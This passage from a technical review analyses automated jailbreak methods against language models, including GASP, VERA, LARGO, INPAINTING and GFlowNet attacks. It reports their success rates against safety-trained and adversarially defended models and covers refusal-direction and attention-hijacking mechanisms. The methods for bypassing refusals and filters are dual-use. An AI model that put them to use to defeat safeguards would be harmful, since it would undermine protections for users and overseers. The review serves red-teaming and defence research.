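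But the percentages for Llama-2-7B match fractions of 43, the number of requests on which VERA succeeded against that model. The transfer test therefore seems to have covered only the easiest tenth of HarmBench. Vicuna answers 24.3% of all HarmBench requests without any attack and may answer a much larger share of these 43. Sending the 43 requests unaltered would show how much the jailbreak prompts contributed.

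### GASP: choosing which suffixes to test

Basani and Zhang (2024) designed *GASP*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, to reduce the number of queries to the target. Like AdvPrompter, it trains one generator for many requests and aims for readable suffixes that make a harmful response likely. Like VERA, it needs only the text of the target's responses.

The generator first learns from about 11,800 suffixes that an uncensored language model wrote for AdvBench requests. These suffixes imitate familiar jailbreak styles, but many may not work on the target. In the next stage, the generator writes 20 to 25 suffixes for a request, and Bayesian optimisation selects which to test.

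To make this decision, GASP represents each suffix as a vector taken from the generator's final layer. It tests two suffixes chosen at random, then fits a surrogate model that predicts scores without querying the target. Lower scores mean more harmful responses. For every untested suffix z, the surrogate gives a predicted score μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z). Suffixes with nearby vectors receive similar predictions, and the uncertainty grows with distance from the suffixes already tested.

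An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose the next test. One simple rule picks the suffix with the lowest value of

μ(z) − βσ(z),

where β sets the value of exploring. With β = 1, a suffix with a predicted score of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 comes before one with a score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, because it has a better chance of being very good. In the main experiments, Basani and Zhang used a rule called expected improvement, which calculates how far each suffix is likely to beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. They then fine-tuned the generator to favour the highest-ranked suffix for each request over the lower-ranked ones.

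Bayesian optimisation only decides the order in which GASP tests the 20 to 25 suffixes already on the list, and by default GASP tests about six of them. Basani and Zhang describe this as a search through a continuous latent space, but it considers only the vectors of those suffixes and turns a chosen vector back into text by looking up the suffix with the nearest vector. New suffixes come from the generator after fine-tuning.

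The experiments offer some evidence that the order matters. With six tests in total, success fell when Basani and Zhang raised the number of random tests from two to three or four, which suggests that the surrogate's choices are better than chance. However, taking the vectors from a much earlier layer of the generator made only a modest difference, so the result doesn't depend strongly on a particular geometry. Comparing the search with six random choices from the same list would measure the search's contribution directly.

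### GASP's results under three judges

Basani and Zhang tested the attack on 100 new requests. The table gives success rates at K = 10 as measured by refusal keywords, StrongREJECT and GASPEval. GASPEval is their own judge, in which a language model answers 21 questions about each response.

| Target model | GASP, keywords | GASP, StrongREJECT | GASP, GASPEval | AdvPrompter, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
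| Mistral-7B | 58% | 84% | 82% | 71% |
| Falcon-7B | 94% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 31% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 34% | 71% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 31% | 64% | 4% |

On Llama-2-7B, GASP's success rate is 0%, 31% or 64% depending on the judge. Basani and Zhang attribute the 0% to the keyword test, which wrongly counts harmful answers as refusals when they also contain warnings. That may be right, but GASPEval has a different problem because GASP uses its scores to choose suffixes and train the generator, which may therefore have learned to score well on GASPEval in particular. StrongREJECT was not used in training, so it is a fairer test.

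GASP beat AdvPrompter on all five targets when scored with StrongREJECT, with its largest leads on the Llama models. But the same uncensored model wrote the training suffixes and the 100 test requests, and was also the generator's starting point and the model behind GASPEval. GASP had no lead on HarmBench, which other researchers compiled. At K = 10, AdvPrompter succeeded on 76% of requests to Mistral-7B and 39% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 72% and 38% for GASP, even though GASPEval was the judge.

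Most of the other baselines had only one attempt. Under StrongREJECT, a single GASP attempt succeeded on 7% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 26% for TAP and 58% for a method that places examples of compliance in the prompt.

It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. Basani and Zhang write that the first suffix from the trained generator should be the most effective, but their published procedure for new requests repeats the search, including its queries to the target. The results on Llama-3-8B don't resolve this. The success rate measured with GASPEval was 6% at K = 1 and 71% at K = 10. If each of ten attempts succeeded on 6% of requests, together they could succeed on at most 60%, and only if no two succeeded on the same request. Either later attempts worked better than the first or the 6% was low by chance.

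### Access, readability and cost

Perplexity, a common measure of readability, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step. AdvPrompter's suffixes had perplexities of 7 to 42 on most targets, compared with about 90,000 or more for universal GCG suffixes. On Llama-2-7B, however, the warm start that improved success also raised the perplexity from 87 to 159. When Lochab and colleagues applied a filter that blocks improbable text, success on Vicuna-7B fell from 70.0% to 58.9% for VERA and from 65.5% to 21.5% for GCG. In Basani and Zhang's survey of 52 people, mostly students, 79% found GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16% chose AdvPrompter's. The survey covered only five prompts from each method.

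| | AdvPrompter | VERA | GASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Probability of an agreeing opening | Judge's score, prior plausibility and diversity | Ranking of suffixes by a judge's scores |
| Access to target | Output probabilities during training | Text of responses | Text of responses |
| Readability | Low perplexity, except on Llama-2 | Mostly passes a perplexity filter | Preferred in a small survey |
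| Cost before the first sample | About 16 hours for a 7B target | A training run for each request | Training in 1/1.75 of AdvPrompter's time |
| Cost per sample | 1–2 seconds, no target queries | One pass through the generator | About six target queries if the search is repeated |

The costs per sample exclude the target's final response and the judge's assessment of it. For closed models, Basani and Zhang also report the total cost of their experiments. Their attack on GPT-4o used 1,723 queries, cost $2.31 and succeeded on 47% of requests at K = 10.

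### When a generator repeats itself

Training on success alone can make a generator repetitive. Suppose one prompt earns an average reward of 0.90 and a thousand others each earn 0.89. A generator that maximises its average reward will write the first prompt every time. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) call this mode collapse in *Stable-GFlowNet*. A collapsed generator can have a high single-sample success rate, but further attempts add little because they repeat the same attack.

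VERA's objective counters this by penalising the generator for departing from the prior. When Lochab and colleagues removed the penalty, success fell from 94.0% to 76.5%. Making the penalty too strong also lowered success, to 87.5%, because the generator stayed too close to its original behaviour.

The experiments measured diversity with self-BLEU, which is based on how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others for the same request. Lower values mean less repetition. VERA's prompts scored lower than those of AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, two methods that modify jailbreak templates written by people. But self-BLEU compares only wording, so ten paraphrases of one attack can look diverse.

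Variety can also be measured by topic. *Active Attacks* (2025) used a classifier to sort generated prompts into 11 categories of harm. A generator trained with REINFORCE repeated itself heavily. Two methods meant to encourage variety, one with a bonus for novelty and one that used a generative flow network, produced more varied text but still converged on a single category. The paper's own method, which moves from easy vulnerabilities to harder ones, reached six categories. This measure could still miss repetition, since one trick might work for every category. Showing that two attacks exploit different weaknesses would require another kind of test, such as fixing one weakness and checking whether the other attack still works.

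Paulus and colleagues tried to train AdvPrompter's generator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO found a working suffix for a single request, but the generator did not learn to attack requests in general. They suggest that the generator had too many possible tokens to explore and that too few suffixes earned a useful reward.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have a different aim from ordinary reinforcement learning. Instead of maximising the average reward, a GFlowNet learns to write each prompt a with probability

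π(a) = R(a)/Z,

where R(a) is the reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. In the example above, the thousand prompts with a reward of 0.89 would each appear almost as often as the best one.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning* (2024) trained its generator in two stages. A GFlowNet first explored possible prompts and collected those with high rewards, and a fresh copy of the original language model then learned to imitate them. Like AmpleGCG and SALSA, the final generator learned from a fixed attack corpus, but this corpus came from the GFlowNet's exploration. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) reverses the order, first fine-tuning the generator to teach it the form of a successful attack and then applying GFlowNet training.

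The usual training loss for these models is

(log Z + log π(a) − log R(a))².

It is zero for every prompt if π(a) = R(a)/Z. But Z is a sum over an astronomical number of strings, so the program has to estimate it during training, and Kwon and colleagues argue that errors in the estimate make training unstable and can themselves cause mode collapse. Their solution is to compare pairs of prompts:

[log(π(a₁)/π(a₂)) − log(R(a₁)/R(a₂))]².

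Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z. If the loss is zero for every pair, the probabilities have the right ratios, and since they must add up to 1, they have the right values too. Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because small differences may only reflect random variation in the target's responses or the judge's scores.

Sampling in proportion to reward creates a further problem if the judge scores gibberish above zero. Kwon and colleagues mention toxicity scores of 0.2 to 0.3 for such text. Suppose 10^30 of the 10^90 possible 20-token strings work and receive a reward of 1, and all the others receive 0.2. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would then produce a working string about five times in 10^60 samples. Kwon and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero if a prompt's least probable tokens are too improbable under an ordinary language model. VERA's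 prior has a similar effect, but it favours the most ordinary prompts even among readable ones.

In the main comparison by Kwon and colleagues, the new method found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the standard GFlowNet, and kept an attack success rate of 92%. This suggests that some earlier collapse came from unstable training rather than a shortage of attacks to find. But Kwon and colleagues reward any prompt that draws a toxic response, so a generator can reach a high success rate by choosing topics on which the target is already weak. AdvPrompter, VERA and GASP have a harder task, because they must obtain an answer to a particular request.

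## Experiments that use the latent space of an existing language model

AmpleGCG, SALSA and VERA train a generator to produce attacks. Other methods skip this training and use what an existing language model has learned. LARGO (2025) adjusts vectors at the target model's input and then has the model turn them into readable text. INPAINTING (2025) uses a general-purpose diffusion language model to fill in the prompt that would precede a chosen response. GASP also uses a language model's vectors, but only to decide which finished suffixes to test first. Neither LARGO nor INPAINTING uses an attack corpus, so their results help show whether a generator needs to learn from attacks.

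### Why vectors are easier to optimise than tokens

GCG has to test many candidates at every step because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token changes the embedding a lot. If the suffix can consist of any vectors, including ones that match no token, ordinary gradient descent can adjust every number in it a little at a time, without testing candidates.

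Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, do this with a suffix z of 200 vectors, placed after the embeddings q of the request. They minimise

L(z) = −log p(y | q, z),

which is GCG's loss with vectors instead of suffix tokens. They describe this as a search of the model's latent space, but z is in the input embedding space, before the model's first layer.

A chatbot accepts only text, so LARGO gives z to the same model as if it were a message and has the model put it into words. The result is a fluent passage of the same length, which LARGO appends to the request and tests. If the attack fails, LARGO starts another round of optimisation from the passage's embeddings, up to a limit of 15 rounds. Successful attacks took an average of 6.4 rounds, or a little under three minutes.

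### What the return to text loses

The vectors can hold far more information than the text. Each embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so the 200 embeddings in z contain about 819,000, whereas 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry only about 3,000 bits. The loss also does not favour vectors that translate well, because it measures only how well the vectors work. Li and colleagues do not report how often the vectors succeed before translation, so it is unclear how much of their effect is lost.

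Other attacks suggest that the loss can be large. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, tested a version of PGD, which optimises a continuous form of the suffix and then converts it into tokens. This version succeeded on 13% of requests to Llama-3-8B, compared with 70% for GCG, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

Optimising vectors directly can also make prompts less readable. *DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) starts with a diffusion model trained to paraphrase ordinary text. As the model rewrites a request, the method uses gradients to adjust its internal vectors so that the target model processes the result like a harmless request. When vectors were optimised directly, without the diffusion model, perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 35 to 299 and attack success fell from 74% to 60%. The diffusion model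 apparently keeps the vectors close to ones that correspond to fluent text. However, the diffusion model has to share the target's vocabulary, and the method needs access to the target's internal activations.

### LARGO's results

The table shows results for 200 AdvBench requests. AutoDAN here refers to the genetic algorithm. The last column shows a control in which Li and colleagues turned random vectors into text without optimising them.

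| Target model | LARGO | GCG | AutoDAN | AdvPrompter | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42% | 39% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51% | 20% | 7% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Phi-3-4B | 79% | 54.5% | 76% | 8% | 5.5% |

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that LARGO beat AutoDAN by 44 points, but that figure is for Llama-2-13B, the target on which its lead was largest. On Llama-2-7B, LARGO beat GCG by six requests out of 200, which could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report success rates of 56% to 86% on 200 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but that benchmark contains only 100 harmful requests.

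The judge counted an attack as successful if the response repeated keywords from the request and contained no refusal phrase. With StrongREJECT as the judge, success on Llama-2-7B fell from 42% to 28% for LARGO and from 39% to 25.5% for GCG. The published examples help explain the drop. In one, the suffix is a note about a delayed delivery, and the target model answers a request about robbing a bank with advice to be patient.

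The random-vector control shows that the optimisation matters, but it may exaggerate how much. LARGO tests a new suffix after each round, up to 15 per request, and Li and colleagues do not say how many attempts the control had. If it had only one, 15 independent attempts at the same success rates would succeed on at most 26%, 32% and 57% of requests to the three models. LARGO's 42%, 51% and 79% are still higher, so repeated attempts with fluent but irrelevant text would not fully explain its success.

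GCG may also have been at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues gave each method the same number of search iterations, even though one LARGO round includes a series of gradient steps and one GCG iteration changes a single token. In a separate test of universal suffixes on Llama-2-7B, they measured 22% success for LARGO and 9.5% for GCG. Zou and colleagues had reached 84% on the same model with a universal GCG suffix, although they optimised it on 25 requests instead of ten.

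LARGO's suffixes transferred better than GCG's in eight of nine pairings of models. Of the suffixes that worked on Llama-2-13B, 31% also worked on Llama-2-7B for the same request. Between Phi-3-4B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which come from different families, 13% transferred, compared with 3% for GCG. Li and colleagues attribute this to "higher-level semantic vulnerabilities" that models share. But they tested only requests that had already succeeded on one model, which are probably easier than average, and they did not measure how often those requests succeed without a suffix.

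LARGO's suffixes had perplexities of 26 to 65 on AdvBench, compared with more than 3,000 for GCG's. Their success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 65% with 300. Li and colleagues suggest that longer passages can encode more of the adversarial pattern, but a long irrelevant passage might also distract the target more. Testing random vectors at each length would help separate these explanations.

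### From response to prompt

Most language models write from left to right. They give the probability of a response y after a prompt x, and finding a prompt that leads to a given response requires a search. A diffusion language model instead learns to restore tokens hidden at random positions in a text, using the tokens on both sides. To generate text, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several steps.

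Because its training hides parts of prompts as well as responses, the model learns a joint distribution p(x, y) over both. Fixing a response y* then gives a distribution over prompts:

p(x | y*) = p(x, y*) / p(y*).

For example, if y* begins a recipe for bread, the likely prompts include requests for one. INPAINTING fixes the opening of a harmful response and has the diffusion model fill in the prompt. It restores the opening after each step so that the prompt develops to fit the opening. Lüdke and colleagues generated the prompts with LLaDA-MoE, an open model that had no training on attacks and no access to the target.

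Unlike a suffix attack, INPAINTING does not include the original request in the prompt, so the generated prompt may ask for something else. In one published example, the original request was for a blackmail message, but the generated prompt asked for an alert about a blackmail email. The target model responded with a generic threat with blanks for the details.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

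Lüdke and colleagues prove a lower bound on INPAINTING's chance of success. Let α be the probability that a prompt from the diffusion model works, meaning that the target's responses to it have an average harmfulness score of at least τ. The budget formula, with α as the chance of success for each attempt, then gives the probability that at least one of N independent prompts works. To bound α, they introduce a reference distribution q over prompts and responses, which they interpret as the distribution of text that language models train on. They make two assumptions about fidelity to q, both in terms of total variation distance:

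- Given y*, the diffusion model's distribution of prompts is within ε₁ of q's.
- Given any prompt, the target's distribution of responses is within ε₂ of q's.

Let S be the set of prompts whose average score under q is at least τ + ε₂. Then

α ≥ q(S | y*) − ε₁.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the second assumption means that the target's average score for a prompt is at most ε₂ below the score under q. Every prompt in S therefore works on the target. By the first assumption, the diffusion model's probability of producing a prompt in S is at most ε₁ below q's.

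Suppose τ is 0.5, ε₂ is 0.1, and 10% of the prompts that lead to y* under q score at least 0.6. If ε₁ is 0.05, then α is at least 5%, and the probability that at least one of 100 samples succeeds is at least 99.4%. If ε₁ is 0.1, the lower bound on α is zero, so there is no guaranteed chance of success.

Safety training violates the second assumption. If a certain request is answered 90% of the time in ordinary text but the target refuses it 99% of the time, ε₂ must be at least 0.89. With τ at 0.5, a prompt would need an average score of 1.39 to belong to S, which is impossible.

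Lüdke and colleagues respond that the assumptions need to hold only for prompts with high scores, and that q could be the safety-trained target itself. That choice makes ε₂ zero, but the first assumption becomes harder to justify because the diffusion model never learned which prompts lead to y* under that target. They accept that the analysis then depends on α, which has to be measured. The theorem therefore explains how sampling could succeed but does not predict whether it will against a particular safety-trained model.

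### INPAINTING's results

The main experiment used 100 JailbreakBench requests and 2,000 prompts per request, with StrongREJECT as the judge. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the request. The paraphrase control used an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B to reword each request. Both had the same budget as INPAINTING, while GCG optimised a suffix directly against each target.

| Target model | INPAINTING | Paraphrases | Best-of-N | GCG |
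|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 100% | – | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | – | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 98% | 59% | 6% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 100% | 41% | 77% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B with MixAT | 88% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

The results on the first three models provide little information about INPAINTING, because random character changes also succeeded on every request. The last three models have extra training against attacks. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to refuse even when its internal activations are disturbed, and MixAT combines attacks on tokens with changes to vectors.

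INPAINTING beat the paraphrase control by 39 to 68 percentage points on these three models, so its success does not come only from making thousands of fluent attempts. The gap suggests that the diffusion model has learned something useful about which prompts lead to which responses. But the paraphrasing model had instructions to preserve the meaning of the request, while INPAINTING's prompts could drift towards questions that the target was more willing to answer. Researchers could test for this drift by checking whether the responses still fulfil the original requests.

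The result for MixAT also depends on the judge, falling from 88% to 45% with the HarmBench classifier. If all requests were equally difficult, a single-sample success rate of about 0.1% would be enough to reach 88% at K = 2,000. Lüdke and colleagues write in their abstract that only a few samples are needed, which does not fit the result for MixAT.

INPAINTING prompts also worked on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with reasoning set to its minimum. With 100 prompts per request, INPAINTING succeeded on 53% of requests and Best-of-N on 13%. GCG prompts optimised on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 4%. The paper does not report a paraphrase control for GPT-5.

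INPAINTING's prompts had perplexities similar to ordinary user prompts, so a filter that blocks improbable text would have difficulty separating the two. But *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) notes that low perplexity doesn't show that prompts would get past modern input filters such as Llama Guard, which Lüdke and colleagues did not test. The reported savings in computation also exclude generating the target's responses, which numbered 200,000 for each model in the main experiment.

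### The objection about filtered training data

Alotaibi and Ahmed question the assumption that the diffusion model matches the reference distribution. Developers typically filter harmful material out of training data, so the model may have been trained on few of the prompts and responses that matter to an attacker. Its estimates could then be least reliable for the responses that INPAINTING holds fixed.

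The attack worked on most benchmark requests despite any such gap. One likely reason is that INPAINTING fixes only a short opening that agrees to the request. The diffusion model has to generate the kind of prompt that comes before such an opening, which does not require the harmful details because the target supplies them. The objection could matter more for specialised subjects that filtering removes almost completely.

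However, high success doesn't confirm the fidelity assumption. A diffusion model could represent q badly and still produce enough working prompts, because fidelity is sufficient for the bound but not necessary for success.

Lüdke and colleagues compare three diffusion models to argue that fidelity matters. On the target with latent adversarial training, Dream (trained on 0.58 trillion tokens) succeeded on 3% of requests, LLaDA (2.3 trillion) on 96% and LLaDA-MoE (20 trillion) on 98%. But Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may explain its poor result better than the amount of data. LLaDA-MoE was trained on nearly nine times as much data as LLaDA, and its success rate was 2 percentage points higher on this target and 8 points higher on MixAT. The comparison also does not vary the filtering, so it cannot answer the objection directly. A direct test would train diffusion models on the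 same data with and without harmful material.

### Ordinary text or a separate set

If a general model of text can supply attacks, some attacks may be part of ordinary text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea by distinguishing two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt is likely to be followed by a harmful response in the text that models learn from, and it should transfer between models because they learn from much the same text. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model. The paper classes GCG and Best-of-N as model-specific, though Best-of-N uses no information about its target and succeeded on every request to three different models.

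On this account, the shared structure that INPAINTING uses is the ordinary relationship between questions and answers. The generator needs a model of text and a way to select prompts that fit a harmful response, but it does not need a separate adversarial manifold, even in the loose sense. LIAR appended ordinary text without regard to the response, and its poor results on Llama-2-7B suggest that the selection is important.

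Learning about attacks can still help. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA further to prefer prompts that had drawn more harmful responses from a target. With 512 responses per request, the trained model consistently beat the untrained INPAINTING attack on models without added defences. Ordinary text therefore provides a good starting distribution, which training can concentrate on the prompts that work best.

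LARGO provides weaker evidence about the manifold hypothesis. It shows that gradient-based optimisation can find successful vectors in a continuous space, but Li and colleagues did not test whether these vectors lie close together or vary in only a few directions. The text made from the vectors is fluent but often irrelevant to the request, so it does not fit the idea of a prompt that naturally precedes a harmful answer.

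An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that successful attacks do not all belong to one set. They trained Llama-3-8B either to resist changes to its input vectors or to refuse prompts generated by INPAINTING, then measured the success of three attacks on 100 requests.

| Additional training | GCG | Best-of-N | INPAINTING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Changes to input vectors | 4% | 0% | 88% |
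| INPAINTING prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% |

Training on vector changes almost eliminated successful GCG and Best-of-N attacks but barely affected INPAINTING. Training on INPAINTING prompts greatly reduced INPAINTING's success rate and halved GCG's, but had little effect on Best-of-N. These results suggest that the three attacks do not all exploit the same weakness, although the effect on GCG suggests that the weaknesses may overlap. A generator that learned to imitate one of these attacks would therefore probably not discover the others.

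## Measurements of whether successful attacks share a structure

Measuring the attacks themselves, or their effects inside the target model, gives more direct evidence that attacks have something in common than a generator's success rate does. Researchers first made such measurements on image classifiers, whose inputs are continuous, so an adversarial subspace has a clear geometric meaning.

### Counting directions in image classifiers

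An adversarial example is an image with a slight change that makes a classifier mislabel it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many independent changes of this kind exist for a given image. Their most successful method looks for the largest set of changes that are perpendicular to one another, have length at most ε, and each raise the classifier's loss by at least γ. If g is the gradient of the loss, a small change r raises the loss by about r · g. The largest possible number of changes is then

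k = ε²|g|²/γ²,

rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. To meet the target, each change needs a direction along which g has a component of at least γ/ε. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the components of g along k perpendicular directions add up to at most |g|², so k(γ/ε)² cannot exceed |g|². Tilting all k directions equally towards the gradient reaches this limit.

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to pairs of networks that recognise handwritten digits. They counted how many directions fooled the source model and how many of those also fooled the target. They then tested random changes within the space the directions span.

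| Type of network | Directions, source | Directions that transfer | Random changes that fool source | Random changes that fool target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Random noise rarely fools a classifier, so these results are good evidence that the two models in each pair share weaknesses. But Tramèr and colleagues consider 25 dimensions a large number, and they explain transfer by arguing that two adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap the more dimensions they have. Work on jailbreak generators instead emphasises low dimension, because it would make attacks easier to learn.

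The count also differs from an intrinsic dimension because it grows with the square of the permitted change, so doubling ε gives four times as many directions. Under the method's linear approximation, only the component along the gradient affects the loss. Twenty-five mutually perpendicular changes can all succeed because each has a small component along the gradient, at an angle of about 78 degrees to it. Each count also concerns changes to one image, so it does not measure whether the same changes work on many images, as a universal suffix works on many prompts.

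Vulnerable models do not always share the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of 3s and 7s by adding an artificial pattern that a quadratic classifier could use but a linear one could not. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but the attacks no longer transferred between them.

### Why text is harder to measure

Perpendicular changes are hard to find when features are discrete, so Tramèr and colleagues used a different method for a malware classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. They sorted the most influential features into non-overlapping groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. The resulting changes are perpendicular because they have no features in common. The researchers found an average of 42 successful changes per program, of which 22 transferred.

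A suffix is less suited to this approach. It has perhaps 20 positions to divide into groups, and the effect of a token depends heavily on the tokens around it. Each position also has tens of thousands of possible values instead of two. Testing random points in the spanned space, as Tramèr and colleagues did for images, isn't possible because a point between two suffixes usually matches no text. Researchers could count directions among the input vectors that LARGO optimises, but they would be measuring attacks that a chatbot's users cannot type. Studies of language models have therefore mostly looked for common structure in what suffixes do to the model.

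### How strong suffixes take over the end of the prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examined the collection of GCG suffixes that Rajput and Subramanyam later used to build SALSA's corpus. The strongest suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it worked on 20% to 60% of the test requests, while many others worked on only a few per cent. The researchers wanted to know what distinguished the strong ones.

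Chat programs insert a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's response. A language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, so the suffix can influence the response directly or through the formatting tokens. To compare the two routes, the researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking the route to the formatting tokens made almost every attack fail, while blocking the direct route to the opening of the response only occasionally did.

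The attacks still failed when the researchers forced the response to begin with an agreeing word, which suggests that blocking the suffix did not work only by preventing the model from agreeing at the start. They also ran the opposite experiment on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but one had a successful suffix and the other had a suffix that had failed. Copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from the successful run into the failed one produced a jailbreak in most cases. This supports a causal reading, because the copying changes the model's internal state at a few positions and leaves the text of the failed prompt unchanged.

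Together, the two experiments show that GCG suffixes work mainly through the same formatting tokens, but not that they pass the same information through them. Many kinds of prompt could act through these tokens because they come immediately before the response.

To measure how strongly a suffix dominates this route, the researchers used the fact that the attention output at a position is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. If y is the total output at the last formatting token and c is the suffix's contribution, the dominance score is

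(c · y)/|y|².

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as random strings, ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's contribution shrank. The paper calls this hijacking.

Dominance also helps to predict how universal a suffix is, meaning the share of requests on which it works. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in one of the later middle layers was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. A similar pattern appeared among attacks that ended in refusal, so dominance is not just a by-product of success.

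Two further interventions suggest the relationship is causal. When the researchers changed GCG's objective to reward attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens, the average success rate across requests rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. When they weakened the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message to those tokens, the success rate on a set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. The suffixes in the second test came from searches on the unmodified models, so a new search might find suffixes that work differently.

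These results are the best direct evidence that the suffixes SALSA learned from have something in common. However, all of the suffixes came from one search method with one objective, which might explain the similarity. The handwritten jailbreaks in the comparison had much lower dominance scores, so this mechanism is not a property of jailbreaks in general.

### The refusal direction

A second line of research looks at the content of a model's internal state. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, defined a refusal direction as

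v = (average activation for harmful requests) − (average activation for harmless requests),

measured at the last token of the prompt. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes it comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They found such a direction in several open models.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. A suffix could therefore weaken refusal in more than one way.

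Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested whether the refusal direction explains why suffixes work on new requests. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each pair, they measured how far the suffix moved the activation away from refusal:

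push = a(x) · v − a(x + s) · v,

where a(x) is the activation for the request alone and a(x + s) is the activation with the suffix. They also measured how far the activation moved in all directions perpendicular to v, and how closely the original request aligned with v.

The table gives the coefficients of a statistical model that predicts success from these quantities. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. For example, a coefficient of 1.06 means that the odds rise by a factor of about 3, and a coefficient of 3.61 means that they rise by a factor of about 37.

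| Model | Push away from refusal | Perpendicular shift | Request's alignment with refusal | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 | 19% |

The push was a strong predictor in every model, while the perpendicular shift had a smaller effect whose sign varied. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. This weak effect is consistent with the success of SALSA, which does not take the request as input. It also weakens the case that AmpleGCG succeeds by matching suffixes to requests, at least if the matching relies on meaning.

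The push is a less independent predictor than it appears. Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds, and for the same request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting. A model about to comply will probably show little activation along the refusal direction, whatever its reason for complying. The push may therefore indicate that a suffix has worked without explaining how.

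An intervention can separate these possibilities. Ball and colleagues added a term to GCG's objective that rewards pushing against the direction. The best of six settings raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the strongest settings reduced it to about 1%. The direction seems to matter, but pushing hard against it isn't enough to produce a working suffix.

### A simple mechanism can accept countless inputs

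Even if refusal depended on a single number, successful suffixes would not have to form a low-dimensional set. For example, a model might have 32,000 tokens, half of which lower a refusal score by 1 while the other half raise it by 1. If the model complies when a 20-token suffix lowers the score by at least 10 in total, then at least 15 of the 20 tokens must lower it.

The mechanism has one dimension because only the total matters, but about 2% of all possible suffixes work, or roughly 10^88 strings. Any position can hold any token as long as enough of the others compensate, so two working suffixes may have no tokens in common. Similarly, in a continuous version where an attack succeeds whenever the sum of 20 numbers is below some threshold, the successful points fill half of a 20-dimensional space, and their boundary has 19 dimensions.

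A generator could still learn this rule by working out which tokens lower the score. It could then write about 10^84 different suffixes using only those tokens, and all of them would work. It would have learned a shared structure, and its success rate would be far above the 2% for random strings. But it would not need a short latent code, and the length of its code, like SALSA's 512 numbers, would not be evidence about the mechanism.

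### Similar representations and transfer

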